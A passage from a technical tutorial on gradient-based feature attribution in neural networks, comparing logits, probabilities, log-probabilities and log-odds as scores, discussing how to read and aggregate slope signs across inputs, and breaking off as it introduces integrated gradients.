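### The problem with the probability

*Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) attributes logits rather than probabilities because gradients through the softmax vanish for highly confident predictions. Srinivas and Fleuret acknowledge the same difficulty with the gradient of the loss, which is close to zero when the network confidently gives the right answer, so random noise from training can easily dominate it. Adding the same function to every logit leaves a probability's gradient unchanged, but that gradient can still be manipulated in other ways. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that adding a tiny, rapidly oscillating function to the loss hardly changes its value but can change its slope greatly. For example, $0.001\sin(10{,}000\,h_k)$ never exceeds 0.001, but its slope reaches 10.

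Lerma and Lucas generally prefer probabilities, and their main argument comes from training. When the network's target is a single correct class, the slope of the loss is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial h_k}=-\frac{1}{p_c}\frac{\partial p_c}{\partial h_k},$$

so the probability of the correct class is enough to determine how the feature affects the loss. With logits, one needs the slopes for all the classes. They also point out that training compares probabilities, not logits, with the desired outputs. But their recommendation has an exception. Methods that are prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, may do better with logits. Methods that add up gradients along a path of inputs suffer less from vanishing gradients, and for these they recommend probabilities.

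Experiments with heatmaps do not settle which score to differentiate. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* warns that a logit's heatmap may highlight regions belonging to other classes, and that these regions may even lower the target's probability. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) plants a trigger in the images that makes the network predict a chosen class, so the right location is known. Explaining logits located the trigger better than explaining probabilities, for both gradient-based and path-based methods, and the results of gradient-based methods varied a good deal between the two choices. However, a score that works well for locating a trigger could still work badly for deciding whether a feature raises or lowers a probability.

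The metric used to judge explanations also matters. *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes"* (2025) examines a method that starts from the softmax output to contrast a class with other classes. The reviewers note that the original experiments judged explanations by their effect on the class probability, a test on which a method that starts from this probability should obviously beat one that starts from the logit.

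A shift shared by all the logits is the more serious problem for finding the sign of a feature's effect, because it can reverse the sign of a single logit's slope. A confident prediction makes the probability's slope small but leaves its sign correct, unless rounding reduces the slope to zero. It therefore makes sense to rule out the single logit first and then look for a score whose slope doesn't shrink when the prediction is confident.

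### Scores that avoid both problems

The difference between two logits, $z_c-z_r$, is one such score. Subtracting cancels any shift shared by all classes, and the softmax cannot flatten the result because it is not applied. The score can also be computed without access to the logits. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) points out for language models that the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the corresponding logits, because the sum in the softmax formula is common to both. This helps when a company offers a model through an interface that returns only log-probabilities. One cannot backpropagate through such an interface, but one can still measure how the difference changes when the input changes.

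A logit difference compares only two classes. In the running example, the feature lowers class 1 relative to class 2 (a slope of 1 − 2 = −1) and raises it relative to class 3 (a slope of 1 − 0 = +1). Both statements are true on every input, but neither determines whether the probability of class 1 rises. The difference is the right score for explaining why the network chose "husky" over "wolf", for example, but it requires the user to choose a class to compare against.

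Differentiating the log-probability doesn't require choosing a rival class. The slope of $\log p_c$ is the slope of class $c$'s logit minus the probability-weighted average of all the classes' logit slopes, so adding the same amount to every logit doesn't affect it. The probability's slope is this difference multiplied by $p_c$. The two slopes therefore always have the same sign, but only the probability's slope is made small by the factor $p_c$ when the class is unlikely. The log-probability's slope still shrinks when the class is nearly certain, because the weighted average is then almost entirely the class's own logit slope.

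Lerma and Lucas tried log-probabilities with Grad-CAM and with RSI Grad-CAM, a variant that combines gradients from a series of inputs, and with few exceptions saw no noticeable difference from using probabilities. This is expected for plain Grad-CAM, because on a single input the log-probability slopes are the probability slopes all divided by the same number, $p_c$, and rescaling for display removes that number. In their illustrated example, the difference was visible only for RSI Grad-CAM, where $p_c$ varies along the series.

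The log-odds of a class against all the others solves the other half as well:

$$\log\frac{p_c}{1-p_c}=z_c-\log\sum_{j\neq c}e^{z_j},\qquad \text{with slope}\quad \frac{\partial z_c}{\partial h_k}-\sum_{j\neq c}\frac{p_j}{1-p_c}\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_k}.$$

The weights in the last sum are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to sum to one. The log-odds slope is therefore the slope of class $c$'s logit minus a weighted average of the slopes of the other classes' logits, and it no longer shrinks as $p_c$ approaches 1. Multiplying it by $p_c(1-p_c)$ gives the probability slope, so the two always agree in sign. In a binary classifier with a single logit $z$, the log-odds is $z$.

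The following table compares the scores for class 1, using the logit slopes of 1, 2 and 0. The ratio between the probabilities of the other two classes is the same for the confident input as for input X.

| Score for class 1 | Slope on input X, probabilities (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) | Slope on a confident input, probabilities (0.998, 0.0015, 0.0005) |
|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 | 1 |
| Logit minus the mean of all logits | 0 | 0 |
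| Probability | −0.12 | −0.001 |
| Log-probability | −0.2 | −0.001 |
| Log-odds against all other classes | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Difference from the logit of class 2 | −1 | −1 |
| Difference from the logit of class 3 | 1 | 1 |

When there is no obvious rival class, *Every Component Is a Lookup* subtracts the mean of all logits. This removes the shared shift, but it gives all classes equal weight, however improbable they are, so the slope of the resulting score can differ in sign from the slope of the probability. Here the score's slope is zero, while the probability of class 1 falls.

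The strongest evidence that the factor $1-p$ matters in practice comes from a different problem, finding the training documents from which a language model learned a fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on invented facts, so they knew which documents were responsible. The methods they tested compare gradients with respect to the model's weights. The cross-entropy gradient for each token is $1-p$ times the gradient of the negative log-odds, so the tokens that the model predicts most confidently contribute almost nothing, even when they state the fact. In one example, the right document ranked 582nd out of 1,000 with cross-entropy gradients and first with log-odds gradients. On one set of 50 facts with 50 documents each, switching to log-odds gradients raised the share of the right documents that the simplest method recovered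 from 0.01 to 0.35. The share reached 1.00 when they also counted only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document.

Their derivatives are with respect to weights rather than features, but the same factor would affect an average of probability slopes over many reviews. Reviews the classifier is unsure about would dominate the average. That may be suitable for studying changes in probability, but log-odds are better for studying how the network uses the feature across all reviews.

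In code, it is safest to compute the log-odds from the logits and never form the probability, because a probability that has rounded to 1 cannot be recovered:

```
z = model.head(h)                                   # one logit per class
rivals = torch.cat([z[:, :c], z[:, c+1:]], dim=1)   # all classes but c
score = z[:, c] - torch.logsumexp(rivals, dim=1)    # log-odds of class c
slopes = torch.autograd.grad(score.sum(), h)[0]
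```

A nonzero log-odds slope on a very confident input does not deserve much weight. On the confident input in the table, the slope's sign depends on whether class 2 or class 3 is the more likely rival, though their probabilities are only 0.0015 and 0.0005. The slope of −0.5 means that the probability falls by 0.001 per unit of the feature.

### The training loss also matters

Binary cross-entropy determines the shared shift in the logits that softmax cross-entropy leaves undetermined. It treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question with its own sigmoid, so adding the same amount to all the logits changes the loss.

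*How to Probe* (2025) studies linear probes, which are single output layers trained on features a network has already learned. It points out that most attribution methods rely on the model's weights in some form. With softmax cross-entropy, a probe's weights can contain the same shift for every class without affecting its predictions, so we cannot expect positive and negative attributions to be well calibrated. Binary cross-entropy penalises a probe for adding a constant positive amount to the logits of the wrong classes, which biases it towards features specific to one class.

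With a softmax, the two sets of logit slopes in the earlier example, (1, 2, 0) and (−2, −1, −3), give identical probabilities and the same loss on every input, so training does not favour either. With sigmoids, the second set gives all three classes lower probabilities than the first whenever the feature is present, so the loss differs.

Before choosing a score, it therefore helps to know which loss the network was trained with. If each class has its own sigmoid, then $p_c=\sigma(z_c)$ depends only on that class's logit, so the slopes of the logit and the probability have the same sign. Separate sigmoids are common when an input can belong to several classes at once, such as a news article about both sport and money. If the classes share a softmax, the slope of a class's logit can have the opposite sign from the slope of its probability.

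Researchers should also state which score they differentiated. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) lists the score first among five things an explanation has to specify, because two explanations of the same output can be about different scores. Lerma and Lucas found Grad-CAM implementations that use the probability, although Selvaraju and colleagues define the method with the logit, so naming the method does not always identify the score.

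| Question | Score to differentiate | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does the feature raise or lower the probability of class $c$, and by how much? | Probability $p_c$ | Nearly zero on confident inputs; rounding can make it exactly zero |
| By what proportion does the probability of class $c$ change? | Log-probability $\log p_c$ | Nearly zero when $p_c$ is close to 1 |
| In which direction does the feature push class $c$, on a scale that confidence does not shrink? | Log-odds of $c$ against all other classes | A large slope can mean a negligible change in probability |
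| Does the feature favour class $c$ over a particular rival $r$? | Difference $z_c-z_r$ | Can differ in sign from the probability slope if there are other classes |
| Does the feature favour class $c$ when every class has its own sigmoid? | Logit $z_c$ | Unreliable if the classes share a softmax |

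## Reading the sign, first for one input and then for a whole class

If the chosen score is the probability, log-probability or log-odds of a class, the sign of its slope shows how a feature affects that class on a single input. A feature with a positive slope is a promoting feature for the class on that input, since slightly more of it would raise the score, and a feature with a negative slope is a suppressing feature. The labels depend on the class. In the worked network, feature 3 suppresses "yes" on input A and therefore promotes "no" on the same input, because the two probabilities add up to one.

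Behrmann, Etmann and colleagues (2017) read signs this way in *Deep Learning for Tumor Classification in Imaging Mass Spectrometry*. They trained networks on mass spectra, which record how much of a tissue sample has each molecular mass, and differentiated the class probability with respect to the amount at each mass. One network distinguished two types of lung tumour, adenocarcinoma and squamous cell carcinoma. Its average slope for adenocarcinoma was strongly positive at 1406.6 daltons and strongly negative at 1410.7, so more material at 1410.7 counts towards squamous cell carcinoma. Earlier work had matched these masses to fragments of cytokeratin-7 and cytokeratin-5, proteins that pathologists already use as tumour markers.

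The probability slopes of all classes add up to zero, so if one class has a negative slope, at least one other must have a positive slope. With three or more classes, finding out which ones do requires a separate derivative for each class.

### What can reverse or blur the sign

Training code already computes the loss, but the sign of the loss's slope depends on the label as well as on the feature, so a score is the better quantity to differentiate. On input A, feature 2 has a loss slope of −0.189 if the correct answer is "yes" and +0.311 if it is "no", although the network's output and the feature's effect on it are the same in both cases. The loss falls as the probability of the correct class rises, which reverses the sign, but flipping every sign back does not correct this in a batch with both labels.

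The sign also reverses if the program's positive class is not the one the user expects. Some tools number classes alphabetically, so a loan classifier with the labels "approved" and "rejected" would output the probability of rejection. Running one obvious example of each class through the network is enough to check which class the output refers to.

Taking absolute values removes the sign. According to *A matter of attitude* (2023), saliency maps generally use absolute values because maps of raw gradients look worse on ImageNet photographs. The paper recommends drawing separate maps for positive and negative gradients instead. It also warns against stretching signed gradients to fill one brightness scale, because a gradient of zero then appears moderately bright. For example, stretching the probability slopes of input A (0.470, 0.118 and −0.353) to run from 0 to 1 would place a feature with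 no effect at 0.43.

Some activations can be negative, which makes the slope's sign harder to interpret. A ReLU feature is zero or positive, so more of it always means a stronger match. But Lo, Cohen and Ding's *Prediction Gradients for Feature Extraction and Analysis from Convolutional Neural Networks* examines a face-recognition network with hyperbolic tangent units, whose outputs lie between −1 and 1. Raising such a unit from −0.8 to −0.7 brings it closer to zero, so "more of the feature" has no obvious meaning. The unit's direction is also arbitrary. Because $\tanh(-x)=-\tanh(x)$, reversing the signs of a hidden unit's bias and of all weights into and out of it leaves the network's output unchanged but reverses the sign of the unit's slope. Before interpreting that slope, one must find out which patterns produce high values of the unit and which produce low ones.

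### The slope and the present contribution

A slope describes the effect of a change that has not happened. To estimate how much a feature contributes to the present score, one can multiply the slope by the feature's present value, which gives gradient times activation. The two can differ greatly. For the worked network with pooled activations of (2, 1.5, 0), the results are:

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
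|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled activation | 2 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Logit slope | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| Gradient times activation | 4 | 0.75 | 0 |

Feature 3 is absent, so it contributes nothing to the prediction, but it has a large negative slope. If it rose from 0 to 1, the logit would fall from 2.25 to 0.75 and the probability from 0.90 to 0.68. The feature is therefore relevant to what could weaken the prediction, though not to why the network answered "yes".

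A ReLU feature's activation is never negative, so its contribution is zero or has the same sign as the slope. But a tanh unit with a value of −0.8 and a slope of 0.5 contributes −0.4, so it currently lowers the score even though increasing its value would raise it.

A partial derivative shows which change to a picture's pixels would make it look more or less like a car to the classifier. In *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015) argue that this does not explain what in the picture is evidence for a car. A region can have a large gradient without containing evidence for or against the prediction. They compared pixel derivatives with layer-wise relevance propagation by changing the regions that each method ranked highest, and relevance propagation explained the classifiers' decisions better on three collections of images.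 Their derivative maps also lost the sign because they combined each pixel's three colour channels into a single magnitude.

### Evidence and counter-evidence in a text

Grad-CAM-Text uses this product to find the evidence for a class and the counter-evidence against it. Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni, in *Human-grounded Evaluations of Explanation Methods for Text Classification*, designed it for networks with a hidden layer above the pooled activations. Their own network has 150 filters, 50 for each window of two, three and four words, and a hidden layer of 150 ReLU units. In the notation used above, the effect of filter $k$ on class $j$ is

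$$E_{j,k}=\left|\max\!\left(\frac{\partial z_j}{\partial h_k},\,0\right)\right| h_k,$$

where $z_j$ is the output for class $j$ before the softmax. Replacing "max" with "min" gives the counter-evidence, which the absolute value turns into a positive amount. On input A, treating the single logit as $z_j$, the three features score 4, 0.5 and 0 as evidence and 0, 0 and 1.5 as counter-evidence.

To turn these scores into an explanation, the method gives each word the sum of the scores of all selected phrases that contain it. It then reports the non-overlapping phrases whose words have the highest totals. For example, the network classified a lukewarm review of kitchen tongs as positive with a probability of only 0.514. The evidence for a positive review included "comfortably in my hand", and the counter-evidence included "not what I wanted". But the reviewer had written that the handles "didn't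 fit comfortably in my hand". The widest filters span four words, so the phrase counted as positive evidence left out "didn't".

The formula uses only one of the logits that go into the softmax, so a filter that raises both the "positive" and "negative" logits would appear to be evidence for both classes. Using the slope of the difference between the two logits would prevent this.

Lertvittayakumjorn and Toni tested nine explanation methods on people, using Amazon reviews (positive or negative) and scientific abstracts (computer science, mathematics or physics). Each of the three tasks used 100 texts per dataset, half of which the network had misclassified. Three online workers answered each question about the reviews, and one student or graduate in a relevant subject answered each question about the abstracts. The reviews had 367 participants and the abstracts had 121. A confident answer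 scored 1 if right and −1 if wrong, and an unsure one scored 0.5 or −0.5.

In one task, participants saw the evidence that two networks had used to reach the same prediction and chose the more reasonable network. The researchers had deliberately trained one network badly. In another task, participants saw only the top three evidence phrases for a confident prediction and guessed which class the network had predicted. The last task used low-confidence predictions. Participants saw the predicted class, its probability, the evidence and the counter-evidence, and guessed the text's true class without seeing the text.

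| Task and texts | Random words | Random phrases | LIME | Relevance propagation (phrases) | Grad-CAM-Text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better network, reviews | 0.02 | 0.02 | −0.02 | −0.07 | 0.07 |
| Choose the better network, abstracts | −0.11 | −0.12 | 0.03 | 0.12 | −0.03 |
| Guess the predicted class, reviews | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.69 | 0.26 | 0.65 |
| Guess the predicted class, abstracts | 0.07 | 0.29 | 0.70 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
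| Guess the true class, reviews | 0.05 | −0.01 | 0.02 | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Guess the true class, abstracts | 0.01 | 0.02 | −0.02 | 0.17 | 0.06 |

(LIME is a method that fits a simple linear model to the network's outputs on altered copies of the text.)

Grad-CAM-Text did well when workers had to guess the predicted class. On the reviews, it scored 0.66 when the network was wrong and 0.64 when the network was right, so its phrases matched even mistaken predictions. It also scored highest on the reviews when workers had to choose the better network, but the difference from random text was not statistically significant, and the workers often disagreed.

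The task with uncertain predictions was the only one that showed people phrases with negative slopes. In that task, Grad-CAM-Text scored 0.51 on reviews that the network had classified correctly and −0.42 on those it had misclassified, which suggests that participants mostly followed the network's prediction. The study therefore gives good support for treating positive slopes as evidence for a class, but little for treating negative slopes as evidence against it. The scores also depend on whether the phrases made sense to people, so a phrase that strongly promotes a class in the network but looks irrelevant to a reader would score badly even if its sign is correct.

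### Should negative gradients be dropped?

Methods that draw heatmaps often discard negative gradients. *GAM* (2021), for instance, interprets the gradients' signs in the usual way but then sets negative gradients to zero. Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues tested this choice in *Grad-CAM++* (2017). Their variant of Grad-CAM computes a feature map's weight by multiplying the gradient at each position by a coefficient, dropping the negative gradients and adding up the rest.

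Chattopadhyay and colleagues tested the heatmaps on 2,510 photographs by darkening each picture wherever the heatmap was weak and measuring how much confidence the network lost. The average loss was 28.5% with ordinary Grad-CAM and 19.5% with Grad-CAM++. When they kept the negative gradients, the loss with Grad-CAM++ rose to 32.4%, worse than with ordinary Grad-CAM. The share of pictures on which confidence increased hardly changed, from 19.0% without negative gradients to 19.1% with them. They conclude that positive gradients are critical for deciding how important a feature map is.

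The coefficients may explain part of this result. With the paper's exponential score, the coefficient simplifies to $1/(2+gS)$, where $g$ is the gradient of the logit at that position and $S$ is the sum of the map's activations. This lies between 0 and 0.5 when the gradient is positive, but the denominator can be close to zero or negative when the gradient is negative. If $g$ is −0.1 and $S$ is 30, the coefficient is −1 and its product with the gradient is +0.1, so a gradient that counts against the class raises the map's weight. Ordinary Grad-CAM keeps negative gradients when it computes its weights and did better than this version.

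The test concerned which parts of a picture support a class. Dropping negative gradients may be reasonable for that, but not for telling whether a feature raises or lowers the prediction. If a feature map has slopes of 0.1, −0.5 and −0.5 at three positions, keeping only the positive slope makes the feature seem to raise the prediction when it mostly lowers it.

### Phrases that max pooling selects by default

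Max pooling selects a phrase for every filter even when nothing in the text matches, so some of the selected phrases are spurious. In the review of the product that "fits perfectly", Jacovi and colleagues found that six of the ten filters belonged to the negative class, though nothing in the review was strongly negative. One of the six selected "fits perfectly" with an activation of 0.92, while a positive filter selected the same words with an activation of 4.12. Grouping the selected phrases by the sign of their filters would therefore put "fits perfectly" in both the positive and the negative group.

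Thresholds remove most of these spurious entries. For each filter, Jacovi and colleagues collected its pooled activations over many texts and recorded whether the network predicted the filter's class for each text. They defined the purity of a threshold as the share of activations at or above it for which the network predicted that class. They then chose the lowest threshold with a purity of at least 0.75. For example, if a positive filter's activation is 3 or more in 400 reviews and the network classifies 300 of them as positive, the purity at 3 is 0.75. The chosen threshold is then 3, unless a lower value also has a purity of at least 0.75.

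A purity of 0.75 is informative here because the reviews were evenly split between positive and negative. If a network predicted "positive" for 80% of its texts, a positive filter that responded at random would have a purity of about 0.8 at any threshold. Purity also falls as the number of filters grows, because each filter then has less influence on the prediction. The cut-off therefore needs adjusting for each network and dataset.

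Thresholds also help with negated phrases. One filter in a network for product reviews had an activation of 9.5 for "is extremely useful" but only 2.86 for "is not useful", because "not" in the second position lowers the activation. Since 2.86 is above zero, multiplying the gradient by the activation would make "is not useful" look like weak evidence for a positive verdict. The phrase's activation is below the filter's threshold, so discarding activations under the threshold prevents this mistake.

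The thresholds only determine which phrases are worth showing and do not alter the slopes. In a network with a hidden layer, one cannot read a filter's class from a single weight. One could instead use the class that the filter promotes on most inputs, which requires combining slopes from many inputs.

### Combining the slopes of many inputs

Feature 2 of the worked network promotes "yes" on input A and suppresses it on input B. The usual ways of summarising its slopes give different impressions:

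| Probability slopes | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 0.470 | 0.118 | −0.353 |
| Input B | 0 | −0.224 | −0.224 |
| Mean slope | 0.235 | −0.053 | −0.288 |
| Share of positive slopes | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Share of negative slopes | 0% | 50% | 100% |
| Mean absolute slope | 0.235 | 0.171 | 0.288 |

Lo and colleagues average the slopes over all images of a class and point out that the result equals the derivative of the average prediction. If feature 2 rose by 0.01 on both inputs, the average probability would fall by about 0.0005. But the slope is positive on one input and negative on the other, and steeper than the mean on both, so a reader who saw only the mean of −0.053 could wrongly conclude that the feature weakly suppresses "yes".

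Lo and colleagues warn that averaging makes no sense if images of the same class produce very different patterns. They compared three photographs of each of three people in their face-recognition network and found similar patterns for each person. However, they compared the overall magnitude of the slopes in each feature map, which is never negative, so two photographs with opposite slopes would have passed the check.

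Counting signs is the approach of testing with concept activation vectors, or TCAV, which *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017) introduced. A user collects examples of a concept, such as photographs of striped objects, and some random photographs. A linear classifier learns to separate the activations that the two sets produce in one layer, and the direction perpendicular to its boundary represents the concept. The slope of the class score along this direction is

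$$S(x)=\nabla z_c(h)\cdot v,$$

where $v$ is a vector of length 1 that points in the concept's direction. The TCAV score is the share of the class's inputs for which $S(x)$ is positive. If $v$ has a 1 for feature $k$ and zeros elsewhere, $S(x)$ is just the partial derivative with respect to $h_k$. A pooled feature is therefore a special case that needs no examples of a concept. As *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) presents the method, it differentiates a class's logit, so for a network with a softmax it is better to use the log-odds.

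*Best of both worlds* (2021) explains that TCAV uses only the signs of the derivatives because nobody knows in advance what size counts as large. But ignoring size can hide a few large derivatives. Suppose the derivative along a feature is 0.01 on 95 inputs and −1 on the other five. Then 95% of the derivatives are positive, but their mean is about −0.04. The feature raises the class's probability on most inputs, yet increasing it slightly on all 100 would lower the average probability. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021) describes a "magnitude" version of TCAV that averages the signed derivatives, which takes size into account but lets positive and negative values cancel.

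The positive share doesn't distinguish zero slopes from negative ones. Features 1 and 2 both have a positive share of 50%, but feature 1 never lowers the probability, since its slope on input B is zero. Reporting positive, negative and zero slopes separately, or dividing by the number of nonzero slopes, avoids this problem.

### Why slopes cancel

Engineers dealt with cancellation in their work on screening, which looks for the few inputs that matter in a slow computer simulation. Campolongo, Cariboni and Saltelli (2007), in *An effective screening design for sensitivity analysis of large models*, describe a method that Morris proposed in 1991. It changes one input by a fixed step at randomly chosen points and divides each change in the output by the step. The result is called an elementary effect, and it is a finite-difference slope. Morris took the mean of the elementary effects, $\mu$,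 and their standard deviation, $\sigma$. According to *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* (2014), Campolongo and colleagues later added the mean of the absolute values, $\mu^*$, to avoid cancellation. For slopes $s_1,\dots,s_n$ the two means are

$$\mu=\frac1n\sum_i s_i,\qquad \mu^*=\frac1n\sum_i |s_i|.$$

For example, if the output is $(x-0.5)^2$, the slope is $2x-1$, which runs from −1 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$. Over evenly spread values of $x$, the mean slope $\mu$ is 0 and the mean absolute slope $\mu^*$ is 0.5. Someone who looked only at $\mu$ would discard an input that completely determines the output. The Morris method page in the documentation for mogp-emulator, a software package for approximating simulations, warns that $\mu$ may mislead for this reason and recommends $\mu^*$ for measuring overall influence.

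The absolute mean $\mu^*$ ignores the signs of the slopes, so deciding whether a feature promotes or suppresses a class also requires the ordinary mean $\mu$. *Design of Experiments for Screening* (2015) explains that a large $\mu^*$ with a small $\mu$ indicates that positive and negative slopes cancel. The ratio $\mu/\mu^*$ measures this cancellation. It is 1 if at least one slope is positive and none are negative, −1 if at least one is negative and none are positive, and between −1 and 1 if the slopes have both signs. The ratios for features 1, 2 and 3 are 1, −0.31 and −1.

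Slopes can have a large standard deviation without cancelling. Feature 3's slopes differ between the two inputs, but both are negative. *A review on global sensitivity analysis methods* (2014) describes how Morris's method sorts a model's inputs into three groups: those with negligible effects, those with large linear effects, and those with large effects that are nonlinear or depend on other inputs. The third group can include a feature that always promotes the class but does so more strongly in some cases than in others.

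At each sampled point, Morris's method runs the model once for every input, plus one more time. For 300 pooled features that means 301 runs per point, whereas backpropagation computes all 300 slopes in one forward and one backward pass. Morris's method also samples points across the whole range of possible inputs, while slopes computed on real texts or pictures cover only combinations of features that occur in the data.

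### Which inputs, and how many

The result can depend on which inputs are used. TCAV uses inputs that belong to the class, the magnitude version uses inputs that the network assigns to the class, and Behrmann and colleagues used their whole training set. The worked network classifies only input A as "yes", so feature 2 promotes "yes" on 100% of the inputs classified as "yes" but on only half of all the inputs. Selecting inputs by their predicted class can therefore hide cases where a feature lowers the prediction for that class. A sensible default is to use held-out inputs of all classes, in realistic proportions, and then look at each class separately.

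It also helps to separate inputs in which the feature is above its threshold from those in which it is absent or barely present, because the slope can have different signs in the two groups. The slopes in the first group show how the prediction would change if an existing pattern became stronger, and those in the second show how it would change if the pattern began to appear.

The average slopes computed by Behrmann and colleagues pointed to a problem with their data. A second network distinguished lung tumours from pancreatic tumours with a balanced accuracy of about 96% on single spectra. Only a few molecules should matter for this task, but the network's average slopes swung rapidly between positive and negative across almost the whole range from 2,100 to 2,900 daltons. The lung and pancreatic samples had been on separate slides, so the network could have been detecting measurement differences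 between the slides instead of differences between the tumours. The slopes did not prove this, but the accuracy alone would have given no reason to suspect it.

The mean slope and the share of positive slopes are uncertain when computed from a sample, and resampling gives a rough estimate of that uncertainty. We draw $n$ inputs at random with replacement from the original $n$, recompute both statistics, and repeat 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the results for each statistic form an approximate 95% interval. If 60% of slopes are positive, the interval for that share runs from about 50% to 70% with 100 inputs and from about 57% to 63% with 1,000.

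This assumes that the inputs are independent. Behrmann and colleagues had many spectra from each tissue sample and often several samples from each patient. With such data one should resample patients, keeping each patient's spectra together, or the interval will be too narrow. The same applies when one customer has written several reviews.

*Explaining Explainability* (2024) describes a statistical test for TCAV that compares the scores of concept vectors with those of random vectors. The test guards against a concept direction that is no better than chance, and it requires learning the direction several times from different examples. By contrast, a pooled feature's direction is fixed, so the uncertainty comes from the choice of inputs. Resampling the inputs does not show how retraining the network would change the result, because a new network would have different features.

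### Comparing features on different scales

The size of a slope depends on the variable's units, so Behrmann and colleagues multiplied each slope by its variable's standard deviation over the dataset. The product estimates the effect of a typical change in that variable. A feature with a slope of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1 scores 0.02, while a feature with a slope of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 2 scores 0.1.

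This scaling is especially useful in networks with ReLUs, because the size of a feature is partly arbitrary. For any positive number $a$, $\mathrm{ReLU}(ax)=a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. Multiplying a filter's weights and bias by $a$, and dividing the weights that lead out of its pooled activation by $a$, therefore leaves every prediction unchanged. But it multiplies the activation by $a$ and divides the slope by $a$.

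Suppose feature 1 of the worked network doubles in this way. Its activations on A and B change from 2 and 0.5 to 4 and 1, and its mean probability slope falls from 0.235 to 0.118. The standard deviation of its activations doubles from 0.75 to 1.5, so the scaled slope stays at 0.176. Gradient times activation doesn't change either. The sign cannot change because $a$ has to be positive, since the equation for the ReLU fails when $a$ is negative. A ReLU feature therefore has a fixed direction, unlike a tanh unit.

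### Three verdicts

A rule for a whole set of inputs should account for both how often each sign occurs and how large the slopes are. The following rule uses two numbers for each feature: the share of nonzero slopes that are positive, and the share of the total absolute slope that comes from positive slopes. The second number equals $(1+\mu/\mu^*)/2$.

| Verdict | Share of nonzero slopes that are positive | Share of total absolute slope that is positive |
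|---|---|---|
| Promoting | At least 90% | At least 90% |
| Suppressing | At most 10% | At most 10% |
| Mixed | Any other combination | Any other combination |

The 90% cut-off is a convention, and a stricter one may suit uses where even a rare reversal would be harmful. If the resampling interval includes a cut-off, the verdict is provisional until more inputs are tested. A feature whose slopes are all zero gets no verdict.

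As with averages, this rule works better with log-odds slopes. For feature 2 these slopes are 0.5 and −1.5, so positive slopes make up 50% of the count and 25% of the total magnitude, and the feature is mixed. Feature 1 is promoting and feature 3 is suppressing, although two inputs are far too few to classify a feature reliably. The feature with 95 slopes of 0.01 and five of −1 is also mixed, because 95% of its slopes are positive but they make up only 16% of the total magnitude.

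With one row of slopes per input, the code is short:

```
pos = slopes.clamp(min=0)                          # negative slopes become 0
count = (pos > 0).sum(0) / (slopes != 0).sum(0)    # share by number
size = pos.sum(0) / slopes.abs().sum(0)            # share by total slope
promoting = (count >= 0.9) & (size >= 0.9)
suppressing = (count <= 0.1) & (size <= 0.1)
```

Multiplying all of a feature's slopes by the same positive number doesn't change either share, so the verdict doesn't depend on the feature's scale. Scaling by the standard deviation matters only for ranking features by strength. This ranking is useful after the verdict because a feature's slope can have the same sign on every input while the feature has almost no influence. For the strongest features, ablation can then confirm that removing the feature changes the prediction in the expected direction.

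Mixed features may be uncommon. In a sentiment network with 256 filters, for example, most filters keep one sign. Grouping the inputs by predicted class, by the strength of another feature or by which hidden units are active can often reveal what a mixed feature's sign depends on. In the worked network, the sign for feature 2 depends on whether the first hidden unit is active, which requires $h_1+h_2$ to exceed 2. When $h_2$ and $h_3$ are both 1, increasing feature 2 therefore raises the probability of "yes" if feature 1 is above 1 and lowers it if feature 1 is below 1.

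## When the local slope misleads: saturation, thresholds and measures along a path

A slope describes the logit exactly only for changes that leave the same hidden units active. A large change in a feature can therefore have a much larger or smaller effect than the slope suggests, and sometimes an effect of the opposite sign.

### Flat stretches and sudden bends

A feature is saturated when it has already had its full effect. *How Important Is a Neuron?* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan, 2018) gives the example of a hidden unit $y$ with value 2 and an output $z=\min(y,1)$. (The paper prints max instead of min, but $\max(2,1)$ is 2 and isn't saturated.) The output is 1 instead of 0 entirely because of $y$, but its slope with respect to $y$ is zero because the output stopped rising when $y$ reached 1.

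Two ReLUs can together impose a ceiling that a single ReLU lacks. For non-negative $y$, $\min(y,1)=\mathrm{ReLU}(y)-\mathrm{ReLU}(y-1)$, so the second unit switches on at 1 and cancels any further increase. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026), a study of why language models overstate their confidence, avoids plain gradients because a fully activated neuron can be critical to the output and still have a gradient near zero.

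Feature 1 has a zero slope on input B because its activation is 0.5, and the first hidden unit stays off until the feature exceeds 1. Raising the feature by 0.4 doesn't change the logit, but raising it by 1.5 turns B into A and lifts the logit from −1.5 to 0.5.

Just past a threshold, the slope has the right sign but exaggerates what the feature contributes. With pooled activations of (1.01, 1, 1), feature 1 again has a slope of 2, so gradient times activation gives it an attribution of 2.02. Removing the feature would lower the logit by only 0.02, because the first hidden unit switches off almost as soon as the activation starts to fall. Dhamdhere and colleagues call this overshooting and illustrate it with an output of $\max(y-1,0)$, where $y$ is close to 1. They write $y=1-\epsilon$, where the slope is zero, but the argument works for $1+\epsilon$.

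One can detect such bends by summing gradient times activation over all features and comparing the total with the logit. On input A the products are 4, 0.5 and −1.5, which sum to 3, while the logit is 0.5. The difference comes from the biases. If the layers above the pooled activations had no biases, scaling all the activations by the same positive number would leave the same ReLUs active, so the products would sum exactly to the logit.

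### Adding up slopes along a path

Integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan, Taly and Yan introduced in 2017, replaces the slope at one point with the average slope along a line. The line starts at a baseline $h'$ and ends at the actual activations $h$. Applied at the pooled layer, the method gives feature $k$ a contribution of

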